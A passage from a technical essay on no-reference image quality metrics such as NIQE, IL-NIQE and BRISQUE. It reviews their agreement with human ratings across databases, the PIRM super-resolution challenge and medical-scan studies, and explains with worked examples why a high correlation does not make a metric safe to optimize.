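With a single feature, D would be the difference between the two means divided by the square root of the average variance. With 36 features, the inverse matrix gives less weight to those that vary a lot and avoids double-counting those that rise and fall together. A lower D means the image is more like the photographs.

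The formula has some odd properties. D is zero whenever the two means agree, however different the covariances are, so patches that are too smooth can offset patches that are too rough. A larger spread in the image's own features also lowers D. Take one feature with a variance of 1 among the photographs, and an image whose mean is 3 units away. If the image's variance is also 1, D is 3. If its variance is 7, the average variance is 4 and D falls to 1.5, although the image's mean is no closer to that of the photographs. (These numbers are a worked example, not published measurements.)

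The order of the patches doesn't affect the NIQE score. If someone cut a portrait into patches and rearranged them, the score would change only because of the new seams. An extra finger or a misplaced eye makes little difference as long as its texture resembles that of a photograph.

IL-NIQE, a later version, comes from Zhang, Zhang and Bovik (2015), in *A Feature-Enriched Completely Blind Image Quality Evaluator*. It keeps NIQE's distance formula and adds three kinds of feature:

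- statistics of brightness gradients, which respond to contrast as well as structure
- statistics of log-Gabor filters, which pick out wave patterns of particular sizes and orientations
- statistics of colour

IL-NIQE also resizes every image to 504 by 504 pixels, scores each of its 36 patches separately against the model of good photographs, and averages the scores. Opposite errors in different patches therefore can't cancel out as they can in NIQE. Patch-by-patch scoring did worse than NIQE when it used NIQE's old features, and helped only when combined with the new ones.

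Four volunteers collected 400 photographs for IL-NIQE's model, and Zhang and colleagues kept the 90 that at least five of seven observers judged very good in quality. They call the metric "completely blind" because its model uses no ratings of distorted images, but they chose its settings by the rank correlation between its scores and the ratings of 544 images from TID2008. This probably gave IL-NIQE only a small advantage, since its results changed little when they varied the three main settings.

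### Tests on other databases

On LIVE, metrics built without ratings lost little accuracy. The University of Colorado Boulder's web page *Completely Blind Algorithms* lists rank correlations of 0.9135 for NIQE and 0.902 for IL-NIQE. Results on other databases were very different. Zhang and colleagues published the rank correlations below on their project page. TID2013 is an enlarged version of TID2008. The two LIVE MD sets contain photographs with two distortions, blur and JPEG compression in the first set and blur and noise in the second.

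| Test database | BRISQUE, trained on LIVE | BRISQUE, trained on TID2013 | NIQE | IL-NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | – | 0.088 | 0.906 | 0.898 |
| TID2013 | 0.367 | – | 0.311 | 0.494 |
| CSIQ | 0.557 | 0.639 | 0.627 | 0.815 |
| LIVE MD1 | 0.791 | 0.625 | 0.871 | 0.891 |
| LIVE MD2 | 0.299 | 0.184 | 0.795 | 0.882 |

BRISQUE scored 0.896 on four types of distortion in TID2008 but only 0.367 on all of TID2013. It also scored only 0.299 on images with both blur and noise, although it had trained on each separately. NIQE did much better on those images, which supports the idea that a metric built without human ratings is less tied to particular distortions. On TID2013, however, NIQE did even worse than BRISQUE.

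Unfamiliar distortions can't fully explain the strangely low 0.088 on LIVE, because TID2013 includes the four common distortions that make up most of LIVE. All five rating-trained metrics in the comparison scored below 0.1 in this test, yet two of them, including BRISQUE, reached about 0.65 on CSIQ. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to poor generalization, but something in the set-up may have contributed. The more moderate drops elsewhere in the table are better evidence for their point.

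Unfamiliar distortions only partly explain BRISQUE's poor results on TID2013. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on 80% of that database and tested it on the rest, its median correlation was still only 0.573, compared with 0.933 for the same procedure on LIVE.

*Opinion-Unaware Blind Image Quality Assessment using Multi-Scale Deep Feature Statistics* (2024) reports NIQE scores of 0.906 on LIVE and 0.311 on TID2013, nearly identical to the earlier results. On KADID, another large database, NIQE scores 0.378 and IL-NIQE scores 0.541.

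All these databases contain deliberately damaged photographs. *Massive Online Crowdsourced Study of Subjective and Objective Picture Quality* (Ghadiyaram and Bovik, 2016) points out that pictures from ordinary mobile cameras usually have complex mixtures of distortions, which simulated damage doesn't necessarily reproduce. *Automatic quality prediction of authentically distorted pictures* reports rank correlations of 0.60 for BRISQUE and 0.42 for NIQE on a database of such pictures. The US telecommunications agency NTIA tested BRISQUE, NIQE, IL-NIQE and several other no-reference metrics on six datasets and concluded that they were inaccurate for consumer applications.

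### Changes that hardly affect the features

Zhang and colleagues found some distortions in TID2013 on which every metric they tried performed poorly. These included shifts in overall brightness, changes in contrast or colour saturation, and scattered blocks of damage. The researchers suggest that existing features may not capture such changes, but they also wonder whether the human ratings of these images are reliable.

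BRISQUE's first formula explains much of the problem with brightness and contrast. Making the whole picture brighter by a fixed amount raises I and μ equally, so I − μ stays the same. As long as no pixel reaches pure white, the coefficients don't change, and neither do the BRISQUE and NIQE scores.

Contrast almost disappears too. Suppose the local standard deviation is 20. Mattiussi gives 10 to 40 as the usual range in the structured regions of ordinary 8-bit photographs. Halving the contrast halves both I − μ and σ:

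$$\frac{I-\mu}{20+1}=\frac{I-\mu}{21}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\frac{(I-\mu)/2}{10+1}=\frac{I-\mu}{22}.$$

In this worked example, the divisor goes from 21 to an effective 22, so each coefficient shrinks by less than 5%. The variance of the coefficients and the size of the products fall by about 9%, and the shape of their distributions doesn't change. Laplacian variance would fall by 75%. A viewer would notice at once that the picture looked washed out. How much NIQE's score would change depends on how much these features vary among its model photographs.

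The constant C matters more in smooth areas. If the local deviation is only 2, halving the contrast halves the numerator but lowers the divisor only from 3 to 2, so the coefficients shrink by a quarter. Fading is therefore easier to detect from the coefficients in a low-contrast picture of fog than in a picture of a brick wall.

Changing saturation without changing brightness also has no effect on BRISQUE or NIQE scores. IL-NIQE has features for both contrast and colour, but Zhang and colleagues still found its results on these distortions unsatisfactory. The colour features raised its average correlation across five test sets only from 0.637 to 0.645. A generator could therefore produce pale or garish pictures and still score almost as well on all three metrics.

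### NIQE on compressed video

The most detailed test of NIQE outside photographs comes from a group at Moscow State University that regularly compares video encoders. In *Barriers towards no-reference metrics application to compressed video quality analysis*, Zvezdakova, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) grouped a collection of 15,833 videos into 28 clusters and took one full-HD video from each. They compressed each video with two encoders at three speed settings and seven bit rates, which made 1,176 streams. A higher bit rate uses more data for each second of video and normally gives a better picture, so a sound metric's scores should improve as the bit rate rises.

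For most of the videos, NIQE scores improved as the bit rate rose. The clearest failures involved fine texture. In a video of a playground with detailed grass and sand, both encoders got a worse NIQE score at 4,000 kilobits per second than at 2,000 at one speed setting. In a time-lapse of a bay, one encoder scored worse at 2,000 than at 1,000. The lower bit rate had smoothed the waves and the grass. According to Zvezdakova and colleagues, NIQE treats finely textured grass as noise, so it rates the blurred version as cleaner.

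Sharpness metrics err in the opposite direction, since false texture can raise their scores. Hassen and colleagues suggested combining the two kinds of metric, which might reduce the errors of both. The combination would not detect errors that leave both scores unchanged, such as wrong anatomy.

NIQE also gave extremely bad scores to the black frames that often open videos, and these could distort the average for a whole video. Zvezdakova and colleagues suspect that the training photographs included nothing similar. NIQE's design is consistent with this explanation, because every coefficient in a uniformly black patch is zero, which leaves no distribution to fit, and NIQE's designers built the reference model only from high-contrast patches. Zvezdakova and colleagues gave full weight to frames with scores below 15, steadily less weight as scores rose to 40, and none above that. This corrected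 the results for some videos but did not solve the problem with texture.

They also report a case in NIQE's favour. In a grainy music clip, one encoder scored worse at 4,000 kilobits per second than at 2,000, and looking at the frames confirmed that the higher bit rate had more visible compression artifacts. A score that worsens as the bit rate rises is therefore sometimes correct, and only human viewers can judge when it is.

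For five of the videos, 473 people compared the compressed versions in pairs and gave 22,542 valid answers. Zvezdakova and colleagues computed the linear correlation between each metric and these judgments for each video, then averaged the five correlations. NIQE averaged 0.85, the lowest of the metrics they tested. PSNR averaged 0.98, and one version of VMAF, a full-reference video metric, averaged 0.99. NIQE's lowest correlation was on the playground video.

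The sample of five videos was small, and the test was easy for NIQE. None of the videos contained black frames or animation, and the correlations compared only versions of the same video, so differences in content could not skew the results as they could in the photograph databases. This also partly explains the high figure for PSNR, since almost any measure of error correlates closely with viewers' ratings when the only change is how strongly an encoder compresses one video.

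Zvezdakova and colleagues also object to no-reference metrics as the main criterion because an encoder could win the comparison by producing a perfect-looking video that has little in common with the original. This was a warning in 2019 about how developers might respond to a ranking, and the group did not test it.

### A version of NIQE for medical scans

Mattiussi's RIQE paper tests separately whether a naturalness metric can detect damage and whether it can rank attempts to repair it. RIQE applies NIQE's method to computed tomography (CT), with a reference model fitted to 3,792 scan slices from 158 patients. Scans taken with a lower X-ray dose are noisier, and RIQE gave the noisier version the worse score in 470 of 480 pairs from patients whose scans were not used in the fitting.

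Mattiussi then ran noisy abdominal slices through several noise filters and measured how much of a small, faint artificial lesion would survive each one. A bilateral filter, which is designed to smooth an image while preserving strong edges, improved the RIQE score of every slice, even at a strength that left only 29% of the lesion's signal. An index of how detectable the lesion was fell from 0.51 to 0.33. Plain Gaussian smoothing that altered the image by the same amount left 70% of the signal and an index of 0.48 but never improved the score. Mattiussi concludes that RIQE is suitable for ranking a degraded image against its source but should not be the only criterion for choosing or tuning a denoiser.

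CT slices are not photographs, and the index comes from a mathematical model of detection that Mattiussi did not calibrate to human readers. The experiment also shows how much these metrics depend on their reference images and settings. With a model fitted to photographs and NIQE's published settings, the same code gave every low-dose abdominal slice a better score than its cleaner counterpart. In one large group of these abdominal scans, the median local deviation was only 1.85 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. At that level, the constant C = 1 is not negligible, so the normalization is incomplete and noise strength directly affects the features.

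## What agreement with human ratings establishes

The correlations in the last two sections depend on the metric, but also on the photographs, the kinds of damage and how widely quality varies within each collection. The early collections contained no generated images.

### How the LIVE database got its ratings

LIVE, the database that Mittal and colleagues used to train and test BRISQUE, is a typical example. *LIVE Image Quality Assessment Database* (Sheikh, Wang and colleagues, 2003) describes how viewers rated the database's first batch of JPEG images. The researchers compressed 29 colour photographs by different amounts to make 175 images, and divided these between two sessions that both included the 29 originals. After a short training, viewers saw the images in random order and rated each one by marking a point on a continuous scale with five equal regions, labelled "Bad", "Poor", "Fair",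 "Good" and "Excellent". The researchers converted the marks to numbers from 1 to 100, removed outliers and averaged the remaining ratings of each image.

The second release is the full set of 779 distorted images, with 145 to 175 for each of the five types of distortion. *A Statistical Evaluation of Recent Full Reference Image Quality Assessment Algorithms* (Sheikh, Sabir and Bovik, 2006) reports about 25,000 judgments by about two dozen viewers. This release gives difference scores instead of plain mean opinion scores. A difference score is how far viewers rated the distorted image below its original, so an image gains no advantage from showing a pretty scene.

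A mean opinion score, the average of human ratings, is only an estimate. *Beyond Correlation* (Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines, 2024) reports that the 95% confidence interval around it can be 0.5 to 0.7 points with 24 raters and more than 1.5 points with six. Opinion scores are also relative. As speech synthesis improved, listeners changed the scores they gave to the same recordings of older systems.

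### From ratings to a correlation

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. As *BLeSS* (2018) explains, one ranks the N images by the metric and again by the ratings, and computes

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{N}(X_i-Y_i)^2}{N(N^2-1)},$$

where X and Y are an image's two ranks. (The formula assumes no ties.) Identical orders give 1, and exactly opposite orders give −1. Suppose there are ten images and the metric swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. Each of the ten ranks is then off by one, the sum is 10, and ρ is 0.94.

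If scores and ratings both follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.94 means that the metric puts about 89% of the image pairs in a large collection in the same order as the ratings. Many of those pairs are easy to order, such as a nearly perfect photograph and a badly blurred one.

Researchers usually report a linear correlation as well, which is highest when scores and ratings lie on a straight line. A good metric can miss that line simply because its scale is curved. It may, for example, use half its range on images that viewers all consider terrible. Researchers therefore first fit an S-shaped logistic curve, such as

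$$f(x)=a+\frac{b}{1+e^{-c(x-d)}},$$

choosing a, b, c and d so that the converted scores come as close as possible to the ratings. BRISQUE's linear correlation on LIVE after this step was 0.942, nearly the same as its rank correlation of 0.940.

Neither correlation depends much on the metric's scale. Taking the logarithm of every score, or cubing it, leaves the rank correlation unchanged, and the fitted curve compensates for much of the change in the linear correlation. A high correlation therefore doesn't show how much better an image looks when its score rises by one point, or whether another point would improve it at all.

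Researchers guard against overfitting by splitting the database by content and repeating the test on a second database, as Mittal and colleagues did for BRISQUE. Passing these tests supports the conclusion that the metric can order new photographs roughly as viewers do if the damage resembles that in the database. Ghadiyaram and Bovik, in *Perceptual Quality Prediction on Authentically Distorted Images*, observe that metrics trained on the older databases learn to predict judgments of artificial distortions, which usually occur one at a time. On the web page for the LIVE database, its creators, Sheikh and colleagues, write that they can't claim their experiments were exhaustive or precise in every respect, and ask users to take the limits into account.

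### Why a wide range of quality raises the correlation

LIVE uses compression levels chosen to spread the quality scores roughly evenly over the entire scale. This is sensible for a general test, but it also makes high correlations easier to get.

Suppose a metric's score equals the true quality plus a random error, and the error is equally large for good and bad images. Let r be the correlation over the full collection. In a subset where the standard deviation of quality is only s times as large, the correlation becomes

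$$r_s=\frac{rs}{\sqrt{r^2s^2+1-r^2}}.$$

A metric's correlation with human ratings would drop from r = 0.94 to 0.81 if the spread of quality fell by half, to 0.57 at a quarter of the spread and to 0.27 at a tenth. These are worked examples, not published measurements. The metric's scores would be as accurate as before, but its errors would be larger compared with the differences in quality it has to detect.

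Ragano and colleagues demonstrated the effect by simulating 1,000 points with a correlation of 0.80 and splitting them into three equal groups, within which the correlations were much lower. For normally distributed data, theory predicts about 0.58 in the outer groups and 0.31 in the middle one. They found similar drops in real data when they grouped speech recordings by opinion score and computed the correlation of PESQ, the speech metric from the first section, within each group. SSIM, a full-reference image metric, followed the same pattern on compressed photographs. *REQA* (2022) calls this the range effect and illustrates it with a learned quality model on undoctored photographs, so the problem isn't confined to hand-built metrics.

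Some of the drop in correlation within a narrow quality band comes from the raters. When two items are almost equally good, a different panel might well have ranked them the other way round, and no metric can reliably predict an order that depends on the panel. Ragano and colleagues therefore propose counting only pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. On one speech database, PESQ had a rank correlation of 0.90 but ordered 96% of such pairs correctly. A low correlation within a narrow band is thus weaker evidence against a metric than it looks, unless the ratings are precise enough to establish the order.

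Real differences between metrics also appear near the top of the quality scale. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) divides compressed images at one just-noticeable difference, roughly the point where viewers begin to see the damage. Correlations with human ratings were generally lower below that point than above it. Learned metrics did worse overall than conventional ones, probably because most were trained on few images of such high quality.

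Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Granular*, split a database of smartphone photographs at the median opinion score. CLIP-IQA correlated better with viewers' ratings on the better photographs, while NIQE did so on the badly degraded ones. They also drew two equally large subsets from one database, with different mixes of good and bad images, and found that the ranking of PSNR and SSIM reversed between them. The order of two metrics on a benchmark can thus depend on how many bad images it contains. Chen and colleagues point out that most outputs of current generators already have high quality, so a metric for judging them has to be accurate on high-quality images.

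### The PIRM challenge

In 2018 the Perceptual Image Restoration and Manipulation (PIRM) workshop held a competition that tested hand-built metrics on images containing invented detail. *2018 PIRM Challenge on Perceptual Image Super-resolution* (Blau, Mechrez and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first to rank super-resolution methods by perceptual quality. Entrants had to enlarge 100 small images by a factor of four in each direction, without access to the full-size originals.

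Earlier competitions had ranked entries by measures like PSNR, which favour blurry results. The PIRM organizers instead used a "perceptual index" that combined two no-reference metrics:

$$\mathrm{PI}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big((10-\mathrm{Ma})+\mathrm{NIQE}\big).$$

Ma is a metric that Chao Ma and colleagues published in 2017. It computes hand-designed image statistics and maps them to a score with a regression trained on human ratings of super-resolved images. Higher Ma scores and lower NIQE scores are better, so a lower index is better.

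If the index had been the only measure, an entrant could have submitted unrelated photographs and received excellent scores. To prevent this, the organizers also measured the root mean squared error (RMSE) between each entry and the originals, in grey levels. They set three regions with error limits of 11.5, 12.5 and 16, and the entry with the lowest index in each region won. Permitting more error allowed a better index, and the winning scores were 2.709, 2.199 and 1.978.

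Twenty-one teams took part in the test phase. The organizers then asked 35 raters to judge the top ten entries and two older networks, EDSR and EnhanceNet. Each rater scored the output of all 12 methods on 20 images, from 1 ("definitely fake") to 4 ("definitely real"). The raters never saw the originals, so they judged how natural a picture looked, not how faithful it was to the original.

The index is hand-built and computed without the original images. Across the ten entries, its rank correlation with the mean ratings was 0.83. NIQE and LPIPS also correlated strongly with the ratings, while Ma's metric and BRISQUE correlated moderately. RMSE and SSIM, two standard metrics that compare each image with its original, correlated negatively, meaning that entries closer to the originals tended to look less real.

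The organizers also compared the metrics with human ratings for only the methods with a mean rating above 2.3, where progress would have to come from. In this group, NIQE and the index still agreed with the ratings, but Ma's metric, BRISQUE and LPIPS no longer did. NIQE and BRISQUE use the same image features, so a likely reason for their different results is BRISQUE's regression, which was trained on ratings of compression, blur and noise.

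This is evidence in favour of hand-built metrics. The entrants knew the scoring rule and had a validation set to practise on, yet better index scores generally went with more realistic pictures. In the region with the strictest error limit, the best entry improved the index by 45% compared with EDSR but had 7% more error, and raters found the entries there far more realistic than EDSR's output. However, the entries were only moderately optimized for the index. Blau and colleagues describe many training losses that the teams used, mostly discriminators and comparisons of neural-network features, but the index is not among them.

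The rank correlation of 0.83 is also imprecise because it is based on only ten entries. The squared rank differences sum to about 28, while swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on would give a sum of 10. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.96 for the correlation. Ragano and colleagues found in their simulation that correlation coefficients become stable only at around 100 data points. The result above a rating of 2.3 is based on even fewer methods.

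Blau and colleagues partly made up for this by analysing the 480 individual outputs from 12 methods on 40 images. They subtracted each image's average rating and average metric score, so that easy images would not distort the comparison. The pattern was similar, with NIQE and the index agreeing best with raters, especially among the better outputs. But the outputs still came from only 12 methods, and the only new entries the raters saw were ones the index had already placed near the top, so the study would have missed any team that produced beautiful pictures with a poor index score.

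Within each region, the index did not always rank the methods as the raters did. The range effect probably explains part of this. In the region with the loosest error limit, the top nine scores ran only from 1.978 to 2.136, while the winners of the strictest and loosest regions were 0.73 apart. The index could separate methods with blurry, conservative output from those that produced convincing texture, but it was less reliable for ranking two methods that both produced convincing texture. Blau and colleagues concluded that better metrics were urgently needed.

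Averages over many images also hid the fact that ratings depended on image content. On a picture of a building, EDSR's output, which adds little invented detail, looked pleasing. The methods with the loosest error limit bent the building's structure, and viewers rated their output unsatisfactory. On a carved stone with fine irregular detail, the invented texture those methods added looked better. NIQE is barely sensitive to structural errors like those in the building.

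### Choosing between two super-resolved images

Seven years later, Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues tested no-reference metrics on a much larger set of human preferences. SBS180K contains 176,440 pairs of images. The two images in each pair were made from the same small original by different super-resolution models, and the database records the share of annotators who preferred the second image. The researchers took three random pairs for each of the 404 combinations of models, 1,212 pairs in all, and counted how often each metric gave the better score to the image that most annotators preferred. They tried 20 metrics in 42 variants. The table shows ten of them; guessing would score about 50%.

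| Metric | Kind | Agreement with human preference |
|---|---|---|
| PaQ-2-PiQ | learned | 76.4% |
| MUSIQ | learned | 74.5% |
| Q-Align | learned | 73.8% |
| CLIP-IQA | learned | 68.4% |
| Ma's metric | hand-built | 65.1% |
| PIRM perceptual index | hand-built | 62.4% |
| IL-NIQE | hand-built | 57.9% |
| NIQE | hand-built | 56.4% |
| BRISQUE | hand-built | 55.1% |
| PIQE | hand-built | 46.2% |

With 1,212 pairs, the margin of error on each figure is about three percentage points. The 20-point gap between PaQ-2-PiQ and NIQE is far too large to be due to chance. All the figures would probably be higher if Zhang and colleagues had excluded pairs on which annotators split evenly. They excluded these pairs when they ran the seven best metrics on the full database, and MUSIQ then reached 80.0% on the training pairs and 82.7% on the test pairs.

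NIQE's 56% agreement with people is very low for a metric with a rank correlation of about 0.91 on LIVE. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2. Whether NIQE or BRISQUE does better also depends on the software version. In the toolbox's default version, NIQE agreed with people on 56.4% of pairs and BRISQUE on 55.1%. In the version that follows the original MATLAB code, NIQE agreed on 51.9% and BRISQUE on 61.0%.

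In PIRM, NIQE remained reliable among the best methods, unlike Ma's metric. In this comparison, Ma's metric beat NIQE by almost nine points, and the perceptual index, which averages the two, did worse than Ma's metric alone. The two experiments tested metrics differently, which may explain much of the contrast. PIRM mainly compared a method's average score over many images with its average rating, and random errors on individual images largely cancel in such averages. If NIQE ranked the better of two methods first on 56.4% of images, independently from image to image, it would rank that method first on more than half of 100 images about nine times in ten.

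In practice, the errors are not fully independent, because a method tends to leave the same kind of texture on every image. But the calculation shows that a metric can be useful for ranking methods and still be nearly useless for choosing between two images. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of several outputs, or uses the score as a reward, relies on the scores of individual images.

Learned metrics were not always accurate either. TOPIQ, a neural network, agreed with people on 73.1% of pairs when trained on ratings from one photograph database and 58.2% when trained on ratings from another. WaDIQaM, an early neural metric, reached 60.3%, less than Ma's metric, which uses hand-built features. Ma's metric had the advantage of being trained on ratings of super-resolved images, and Zhang and colleagues suggest collecting a rating database specifically for training metrics on such images.

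Even the best learned models agreed only weakly with human labels when all the candidates were good. Zhang and colleagues tested the seven leading models on HGGT, a dataset that pairs each original photograph with four enhanced versions, which annotators had marked as better than, similar to or worse than the original. On the 1,270 sets with at least one worse version, average rank correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.28. MUSIQ ranked a worse version above a similar one in 95% of these sets. The test was deliberately hard, since such sets make up only about 6% of the dataset, and five images with three possible labels give a coarse ranking. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the worse versions either still have good technical quality or contain flaws that can't be recognized without the original.

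The PIRM entries also predate the common use of diffusion models in restoration, and newer methods invent detail more convincingly. *DISRQAD* (2026) presents opinion scores, drawn from more than 100,000 judgments, for 10,000 outputs of diffusion-type restorers and 4,000 of other methods. In one case, viewers judged the restored image better than the original. The paper warns that no-reference metrics may give high scores to plausible detail that the input doesn't support. A viewer who never sees the original can make the same mistake, so ratings of appearance alone can't validate a metric for uses where the detail must be accurate.

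### Generated brain scans

In medicine, false detail can matter more than unattractive detail. Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics that Matter*, tested metrics on real and generated brain scans. They did not include NIQE or BRISQUE. Most of their metrics compare a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones, although they call them no-reference because no generated scan has a matching original. The best known is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It passes every image through a network trained on ordinary photographs, fits a multivariate Gaussian to the resulting features of each set, and computes

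$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features, r stands for real and g for generated. Like NIQE, it measures how far the statistics of some images lie from those of good ones, so its failures are relevant to naturalness metrics in general.

Deo and colleagues altered real scans of brain tumours, either by blurring the edge of the tumour, which a surgeon or radiotherapist needs to locate precisely, or by changing the pattern of brightness inside it. Nearly all the metrics stayed the same, even when the changes were strongest. To measure the practical damage, the researchers had one network outline the tumour and another estimate how well that outline would overlap with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate fell from 0.948 to 0.845 with the blurred edge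 and to 0.881 with the altered brightness.

They then compared three types of generator on scans of blood vessels. On several of the distance metrics, a GAN scored better than a variational autoencoder (VAE), an older type of generator that tends to produce smooth images. But the estimated quality of the vessel outlines was 0.67 for the GAN, 0.86 for the VAE and 0.91 for a diffusion model. A developer who used those metrics to choose between the GAN and the VAE would have picked the GAN, whose images were less suitable for the task.

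Deo and colleagues compared the metrics with one network's estimate of another network's accuracy, not with radiologists' opinions. That estimate also missed flaws, barely changing when the researchers removed a rare type of anatomy from the set or gave brain tissue an impossible contrast. The study is therefore better evidence that the metrics can miss damage to a tumour's edge than that outline quality should replace them.

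In one test that doesn't depend on such a standard, Deo and colleagues replaced up to 45% of the scans with copies standing in for leaked training images, and FID and related distances improved. A generator could therefore improve its FID by memorizing patients' scans, without getting better at producing new ones.

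## Why a high correlation does not make a metric safe to optimize

BRISQUE achieved its rank correlation of 0.94 on LIVE by scoring photographs that researchers had damaged in five known ways. A developer who trains a generator on BRISQUE needs to know whether the images with the best possible scores look good, and those images may be nothing like the ones in LIVE.

### The argument

A correlation is an average over a fixed set of images, so a metric can be badly wrong about one image in a hundred and still have a high correlation.

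Optimization moves towards the highest scores, even if images with those scores are rare. For example, when brightness runs from 0 to 255, the Laplacian of a pixel is between −1,020 and 1,020, so Laplacian variance can't exceed 1,020², or 1,040,400. A chequerboard of single black and white pixels reaches that limit, ignoring the borders. Its variance is about 87 times the 12,000 needed for a perfect score on the logarithmic scale mentioned in the section on sharpness.

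For most metrics, the highest-scoring image is harder to write down. But the creators of databases such as LIVE chose images to cover common kinds of damage, not to include whatever a particular formula rates highest. An optimizer can therefore produce images unlike any in the database, and nobody has measured the metric's errors on those images. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind of failure extremal Goodhart and distinguishes it from regressional Goodhart, in which the measure is just an imperfect guide to the goal.

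Learned models have the same weakness because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, their developers train them on finite datasets with a restricted range of distortions. *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (2026) argues that generative models systematically weaken the link between quality metrics and human perception. A high correlation can't rule out large errors on unfamiliar images, though a metric's errors there could turn out to be small.

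Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *HoOPOE*, apply this reasoning to holographic displays, whose images have a grainy interference pattern called speckle. They optimized holograms for CVVDP, a full-reference metric that models human sensitivity to contrast, colour and flicker. In one example, the result scores more than one unit higher than a hologram made with their own, simpler loss. A one-unit lead should mean that 75% of viewers prefer the higher-scoring image, but that image looks worse.

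Gradient descent on a complicated metric can get stuck in a poor solution, so Chen and colleagues repeated the optimization from different starting points. The runs reached different solutions with similarly good scores, which suggests that the optimizer was working and the metric was giving good scores to poor images. However, the claim that the CVVDP image looks worse rests on their own judgment, because their main study with viewers did not include CVVDP.

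### A toy example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a metric's score is the sum of an image's true quality Q and an error E,

$$S = Q + E,$$

where Q and E are independent and average zero over the test set, and Q has a standard deviation of 1. If the error has standard deviation σ, the correlation between score and quality is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.94 therefore means that σ is 0.36, so the errors are about a third as large as the differences in quality.

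Now suppose an image can be changed in a way that never occurs in the test set. Each step of this change lowers the quality by 0.5 and raises the error by 2, so the score rises by 1.5. After four steps, an image that started out average has a score of 6, more than five standard deviations above the test-set average. Its quality is −2, worse than about 98% of the test images. The reported correlation is still 0.94 because the test images have not changed.

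If the test images had also varied along this direction, with a standard deviation of one step, the correlation would have been only 0.12, low enough to reveal the problem.

But a few such images would have lowered the correlation only slightly. If 1% of the test images had been four steps along, and quality and error otherwise followed bell curves, the rank correlation would have fallen from about 0.93 to 0.88. Yet those bad images would have taken nearly all the places in the top 1% by score, the range that optimization pushes a model's outputs toward.

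The example assumes that a harmful direction exists and that the optimizer can follow it. For some metrics this is easy to confirm. Adding random noise to a photograph, for example, makes it look worse but raises its Laplacian variance.

### Thirty-six features and 262,144 pixels

Any metric that summarizes an image with a few numbers can be expected to miss many small changes to the pixels. BRISQUE and NIQE each compute 36 features, while a greyscale image of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 brightness values. For a typical image, small pixel changes in at least 262,108 independent directions leave all 36 features the same, to a first approximation.

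With 256 possible brightness levels per pixel, there are 2^2,097,152 different images of this size. If a computer stores each of the 36 features as a 32-bit number, the features can take at most 2^1,152 combinations of values, so on average at least 2^2,096,000 images share each combination. NIQE uses the mean and covariance of the features over many patches, so it keeps more than 36 numbers, but still far fewer than the number of pixels.

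This proves that very different images must share a score, but not that they differ in quality. Human ratings are single numbers too, and a portrait and a harbour scene can deserve the same rating. A good metric should also be unaffected by some differences, such as the exact position of each blade of grass. The problem arises when a metric is unaffected by something viewers care about, such as colour saturation, which BRISQUE and NIQE can't measure. The counting argument also doesn't show that an optimizer will find the bad images, or that a given generator can produce them. It applies equally to learned models, which also reduce an image to one score.

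In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested the practical effect of this lost information. For each of 17 full-reference metrics, they adjusted the pixels of a starting image to bring it as close as possible to a clean original, as measured by that metric. They started once from random noise and once from a compressed copy of the original.

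The score improved substantially every time. The procedure recovered the original with MS-SSIM, DISTS and two other metrics, but with many of the rest, the final image looked worse than the starting one. Ding and colleagues attribute the failures to metrics that map different images to the same internal description. GMSD, one of the 17, compares brightness gradients at each pixel and scores the image by how much the results vary across it. A severe distortion that is equally strong everywhere therefore gets a perfect score.

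Optimizing the metrics that lose information generally recovered more of the picture when starting from the compressed copy than from noise, so the harm caused by the ambiguity depends partly on the starting point. This test doesn't apply to no-reference metrics because they have no original to recover.

### When a noisy score still helps

An imperfect metric can be very useful if optimization stays among familiar images. In the toy example without the harmful direction, if quality and error follow independent bell curves, an image with score s has an expected quality of ρ²s, or 0.88s. Each extra point of score therefore adds 0.88 points of expected quality, however high the score.

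Keeping the best of 16 random images by this metric improves quality by 1.66 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.77 for a perfect metric. Even a correlation of 0.2, roughly what NIQE's rankings of super-resolved images implied, would give an improvement of 0.35.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) infers that a fall in true quality during optimization points to a kind of error other than independent, normally distributed noise. If such noise were the only problem, true quality would keep rising with the score.

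Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add that even in this favourable case, the correlation among the top-scoring items falls towards zero while their average quality keeps rising. They call this benign Goodhart. So a weak correlation among the top-scoring images doesn't show that optimization has become harmful.

The shape of the error distribution can change the outcome completely, even when the correlation is the same. The table extends the toy example to errors with the same standard deviation of 0.36 but much heavier tails (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom). Heavy tails mean that extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Both columns have a correlation of 0.94, and their values are calculated, not published measurements.

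| Score | Expected quality with normal errors | Expected quality with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 0.4 |

If the metric's errors have heavy tails, expected quality peaks at a score of about 3.5 and then falls back towards the average. An image that scores 4 may be excellent, but a score of 10 is almost certainly due to a huge error. Only about one image in 18,000 would score 6 or more, so a database the size of LIVE would probably contain none.

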